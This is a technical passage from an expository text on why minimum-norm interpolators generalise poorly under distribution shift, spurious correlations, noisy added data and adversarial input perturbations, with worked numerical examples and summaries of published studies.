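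Whether small weights favour a simple rule depends on which rules the network can express with a small weight norm. For example, a very short program can compute parity, the product of d signs, so a looped transformer can compute it with a weight norm that doesn't grow with d. In a two-layer network, the smallest norm that fits parity exactly on all inputs is proportional to d, and the minimum-norm fit to a sample may predict no better than always outputting zero.

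Musat's theorem describes only global optima, the smallest weights that exist, rather than the weights that training finds. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every function, so no training procedure can always reach the minimum. Even at the global optimum, weight decay matches the best possible compression only if its strength is adjusted to the complexity of the task. Drawing small weights at random doesn't give the same preference. If all weights come independently from one distribution, then as the network grows, either small norms become vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produces any output.

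## Test data that differ from the training data

Most of the guarantees so far assume that new inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. When they don't, the minimum-norm predictor can do poorly even if every training label is correct. Suppose the true weights are (2, 0), and the test inputs have variance 1 in the first coordinate and 100 in the second. With no training data, the minimum-norm predictor has weights (0, 0) and an error of 1·2² + 100·0² = 4. Adding one correctly labelled example, the input (1, 1) with label 2, changes the weights to (1, 1). Each weight is then off by 1, so the error rises to 1·1² + 100·1² = 101.

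### Correct examples that make predictions worse

The new fit reduces the squared Euclidean distance between the fitted and true weights from 4 to 2. But the rule splits the label equally between the two coordinates, and a mistake in the second weight adds 100 times as much to the error as an equal mistake in the first. The exact fit that minimises w₁² + 100w₂² has weights of about (1.98, 0.02) and an error of 0.04. The best ridge penalty shrinks both weights to 0.02 and still leaves an error of 3.96. The problem here is therefore the choice of norm rather than exact fitting.

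Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, use an example of this kind to explain why correct extra data can hurt. For true weights (θ₁, θ₂) and input variances λ₁ and λ₂, adding the point (1, 1) raises the error exactly when

λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

In the opening example, this inequality becomes 200 > 6. With the same true weights, the harm begins when the second variance is more than three times the first.

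Their general formula divides the weights that the original data leave hidden into a part v, which the extra data reveal, and a part w, which stays hidden. The extra data lower the error by

vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv,

where Σ is the covariance of the test inputs. In the example, v = (1, 1) and w = (1, −1), so the change is 101 − 198 = −97. Before the new point arrived, the two missing parts cancelled in the expensive second coordinate. Learning only one of them removes the cancellation.

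Extra data can't cause harm in this way if the test inputs vary equally in all directions, or if the training inputs span the whole space. A second correct point that is not a multiple of (1, 1) would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. A single extra point is also safe if it lies along an eigenvector of Σ. The error can increase greatly only if the target's norm is well above that of the original fit.

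Adversarial training adds slightly altered copies of the training images, chosen to fool the model, and keeps their original labels. This makes a model more robust but usually less accurate on ordinary images, and Raghunathan and colleagues wanted to explain the loss of accuracy. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attack changes each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
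|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Standard, plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, plus the same unlabelled images | 91.8 | 58.5 |

The last two methods use an ordinary trained model to label the extra images. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that a version of the last method never has a higher ordinary error than the original interpolator. This version still fits every label exactly but stays as close as possible to the original interpolator, with distance defined by the covariance of the inputs instead of the Euclidean norm. On CIFAR-10, the last method recovered more than half of the lost accuracy, though part of the gain may come from the extra images themselves.

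The loss of ordinary accuracy from adversarial training also shrank as the labelled training set grew, which fits the theory, because enough data span the whole space. Some alterations did no harm. Training on the most damaging of ten rotations and shifts raised ordinary accuracy slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Extra examples with noisy labels

More data can also hurt because of noise. In *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning*, Song, Gu and colleagues (2024) compute the minimum-norm fit to a small dataset from the target population pooled with a larger one from another source. With 600 features of equal variance, 100 target examples, a noise variance of 1 and true weights of squared norm 3, the excess risk of the fit to the target data alone is 2.7. Adding 300 examples from the same distribution raises it to 3.0, the same as always predicting zero. The error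 from missed signal falls from 2.5 to 1, but the error from fitted noise rises from 0.2 to 2.

This time the cause is fitting the training data exactly. With 400 examples and 600 features, the model is closer to the interpolation threshold, where every function that fits the data exactly is sensitive to noise, whatever its norm.

If the true weights have squared norm 5 instead, the same 300 examples lower the risk from 4.4 to 3.7. When the source and target have different true weights, pooling helps only if the squared distance between the two sets of weights is below about 19% of the squared norm of the target's weights. Song and colleagues show that one can estimate the signal strength and this distance from the data, and so decide whether to pool.

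### Features that predict the label only in training

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For instance, a model may learn to identify waterbirds by a water background, then misclassify waterbirds photographed on land. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how reliance on such features changes with model size. They divided each dataset into four groups, by label and spurious attribute, and recorded the error in the worst group.

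In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In Waterbirds, few waterbirds appeared on land. In a synthetic dataset of 3,000 examples, the spurious attribute matched the label 90% of the time. Training gave the rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. The table shows worst-group test errors in per cent.

| Dataset | Best model too small to fit all training data | Models that fit all training data |
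|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6 | above 60 |
| Waterbirds | 26.6 | 42.4 at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5 | about 55 |

Average test error fell as model size increased on all three datasets. The large models classified the rare training examples correctly but failed on new ones from the same groups. When Sagawa and colleagues removed the spurious signal from the synthetic data, or made the groups equal in size, large models had the lowest worst-group error.

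They explain the failure by how much memorising exceptions adds to the norm. Suppose there are 1,000 training examples with labels 1 and −1, and the classifier's output must be at least 1 for the first label and at most −1 for the second. A core feature equals the label in 90% of cases in every group. A spurious feature equals the label in 98% of the training examples, independently of whether the core feature does. Each input also has its own direction, a unit vector perpendicular to everything else, which the classifier can use to correct its output for that input alone. Correcting an output by e then adds e² to the squared norm.

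A classifier with a weight of 1 on the core feature must correct 100 outputs by 2, so its squared norm is 1 + 100·4 = 401. With a weight of 1 on the spurious feature instead, it must correct only 20, so its squared norm is 1 + 20·4 = 81. The smallest-norm fit uses both features, with weights of about 0.15 on the core feature and 0.84 on the spurious one, and has a squared norm of about 70.

| Fit | Squared norm | Error if 2% of test examples are exceptions | Error if 50% are exceptions |
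|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 401 | 10% | 10% |
| Spurious feature only | 81 | 2% | 50% |
| Smallest norm | 70 | 2% | 50% |

The small norm leads to the better classifier as long as the test data resemble the training data. But this classifier gives every new exception the wrong sign, because its stored corrections apply only to the training examples.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for normally distributed features. Relying on the spurious feature requires a squared norm that grows with the number of exceptions, while relying on the core feature alone requires one that grows with the size of the whole dataset. If at most one example in 2,001 is an exception and there are enough noise features, the minimum-norm classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model trained with group weights can stay below one quarter. The proof assumes far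 rarer exceptions than the synthetic experiment had, so it supports the mechanism more than the measured numbers.

This failure comes from minimising the norm on imbalanced training data. Exact fitting alone doesn't cause it, since the fit that uses only the core features is also exact. Giving the rare groups more weight can't correct it, because when a classifier can separate all the training data, training converges to the same maximum-margin solution whatever the weights.

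Discarding training data can make the minimum-norm predictor rely on the core feature instead of the spurious one. If the example keeps all 20 exceptions and only 20 other inputs, using the spurious feature still requires 20 corrections, but using the core feature now requires about four and gives a squared norm of 17. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept 3.4% of the training data, choosing it so that all groups were the same size. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the best small model trained on all the data.

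Later work revises the account by showing that a preference for small weights can make a predictor rely on a spurious feature without any memorisation. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies labels that depend only on a core part of the input, such as the boat in a photograph, while the blue background is merely correlated with the boat. Bombari and Mondelli measure how closely predictions still follow the original label after an unrelated object replaces the boat.

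With more data points than features and no penalty, this reliance is zero on average. A ridge penalty creates it, because splitting weight between two correlated features reduces the norm. For example, suppose each part is a single number with variance 1, the correlation between them is 0.8, and data are unlimited. A penalty of 0.1 then changes the weights from (1, 0) to about (0.81, 0.14).

Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest ordinary test error lies in a range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the spurious part. Tuning the penalty on data like the training data therefore doesn't remove this reliance. They also show that random-feature models behave like linear regression with an added ridge penalty that depends on the number of features. Their experiments on coloured MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 agree with the theory.

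Sagawa and colleagues had found that a stronger penalty *improved* worst-group error in large models, but they trained with group weights, which Bombari and Mondelli do not use. With group weights, a penalty leaves some training errors uncorrected, so the weights can influence the solution.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the spurious directions. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows, for normally distributed classes, that worst-group error rises as a classifier's weights align with spurious directions and falls as they align with core ones. The total norm does not distinguish between the two kinds of direction. Penalising only the spurious ones requires some information about which features are spurious.

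### Harmful and helpful changes in the inputs

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. In linear regression, as described earlier, memorised noise costs about σ²(k/n + n/R) for k strong directions and weak ones of effective rank R. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, extend this formula to test inputs whose variance is a times as large in the strong directions and b times as large in the weak ones. The cost becomes about

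σ²(a·k/n + b·n/R).

The table applies it to 100 training points and five strong directions, in multiples of σ² and without constant factors.

| Test inputs | 1,000 weak directions | 10,000 weak directions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Strong variances doubled, weak ones cut to a tenth | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Strong variances halved, weak ones doubled | 0.23 | 0.045 |

The same shift can help one model and harm another. With 1,000 weak directions, most of the error comes from the noise stored in them, so a change in those directions matters more. With 10,000, most of the error comes from estimating the five strong weights. Mallinar and colleagues saw the same reversal in simulations as they increased the number of dimensions.

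Linear interpolators trained on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 were more accurate on blurred test images, whose inputs have less variance, than on unaltered ones. Adding pixel noise, which puts variance into the weak directions, lowered accuracy.

Neural networks behaved this way only when the inputs had more dimensions than there were training examples, regardless of the network's width. In an image-recognition network trained to fit CIFAR-10 exactly, both blur and noise increased the error, but blur increased it less. The theory therefore explains little about typical image networks, which have far more training examples than pixels.

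Only the second term of the formula comes from exact fitting. Whether a shift is harmful depends on how the test data's variance is distributed across directions. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes the assumption that training and test inputs vary along the same axes. If the weak directions have equal variances in training, the bound on the noise term depends only on the total variance of the test inputs in those directions, however it is divided among them.

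The predictor does very badly when the test inputs have a large enough total variance in the weak directions. In the earlier example, with 100 training points and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001, the stored noise adds about 0.01σ² to the test error. If the test inputs have variance 1 in those directions, it adds about 10σ² instead.

Ridge regression works poorly under such shifts. Tang and colleagues construct a problem in which its excess risk falls no faster than 1/√n at any penalty strength. Principal component regression first finds the strongest directions in the training inputs, then fits the labels using only those. Its excess risk falls at a rate of 1/n in the same problem because it puts no weight on the weak directions. This faster rate requires a signal that lies in the strong directions and a clear gap in strength between those and the weak ones. The problem has fewer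 dimensions than data points, so ridge regression's slow rate comes from the Euclidean penalty and not from exact fitting.

Covariate shift can help when some target data are available for training. Song and colleagues consider a target with equal variances in all p directions and a source with variance κ in half of them and 1/κ in the other half. Increasing κ lowers the risk of the pooled fit when there are fewer than p/2 source examples and raises it when there are more. A small source sample gives nearly noise-free information about the high-variance directions. With more than p/2 examples, the coefficients in those directions cannot fit every source example exactly, so the model must also fit noise using directions where the source hardly varies but the target does.

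### Small changes chosen to do harm

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. A perturbation of length at most r, in any direction we choose, can change a linear prediction by up to r times the Euclidean norm of the weights. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the least sensitive of all exact fits to such changes, but it can still be very sensitive because it has to fit the noise.

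In the example with 10,000 weak directions, the memorised noise adds about 10σ² to the squared norm of the weights. A deliberately chosen change to an input can then move the prediction by 1.6σ, even if the change has length 0.5, about an eighth of the length of a typical input. A random change of the same length typically moves the prediction by 0.016σ. The deliberate change adds a squared error of 2.5σ², about 40 times the squared error that the memorised noise adds on unaltered inputs.

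Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that this gets worse with more data. Noise contributes at least on the order of nσ²/T to the interpolator's squared norm, where σ² is the noise variance and T is the total variance of the weak directions. Benign overfitting requires T to grow more slowly than n, so if σ² is well above T/n, the ordinary excess risk goes to zero while the adversarial risk grows without bound. Without noise, the interpolator's norm never exceeds that of the true weights, so its sensitivity stays bounded. They prove a similar result for very wide two-layer networks in the kernel regime.

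Hao and Zhang also show that a ridge penalty does not resolve the conflict if the variances of the inputs and the true weights both decline slowly. Any penalty large enough to keep the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary excess risk an ever larger multiple of the interpolator's. The excess risk may still go to zero, but more slowly than the interpolator's. In the example, a penalty of 10 on the summed squared errors cuts the noise part of the squared norm from 10σ² to 2.5σ². If signal and noise are equal in size, the earlier bound on ordinary risk rises by only about a third.

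*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) studies classifiers trained to withstand perturbations of the training inputs. On clean data, a tuned ridge penalty gave better robust accuracy than the exact fit with the largest margin. Even flipping enough training labels to make an exact fit impossible could improve robustness, although a tuned penalty still did better on the same data. However, in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible ordinary and adversarial risks if the perturbations are moderate.

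*On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) shows that, for regression targets of a given smoothness, no interpolating method reaches the best possible adversarial risk, whatever norm it minimises, although predictors that fit the training labels only loosely can. The paper also finds that more training data can make an interpolator less robust, and supports this with simulations and an experiment on real data.

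More data can do this because an exact fit reproduces the noise at every training input, so an adversary can move a test input onto whichever training input within reach has the largest error. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the largest error averages about 1.9σ when 10 training inputs are within reach and about 3.4σ when 1,000 are. Narrow spikes let an exact fit predict well on unaltered inputs in low dimensions, but they give no protection against an adversary, who can move the input onto a spike.

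Memorised noise probably explains only part of neural networks' fragility. The standard CIFAR-10 network classified under 1% of the attacked images correctly, even though few of its training labels are wrong.
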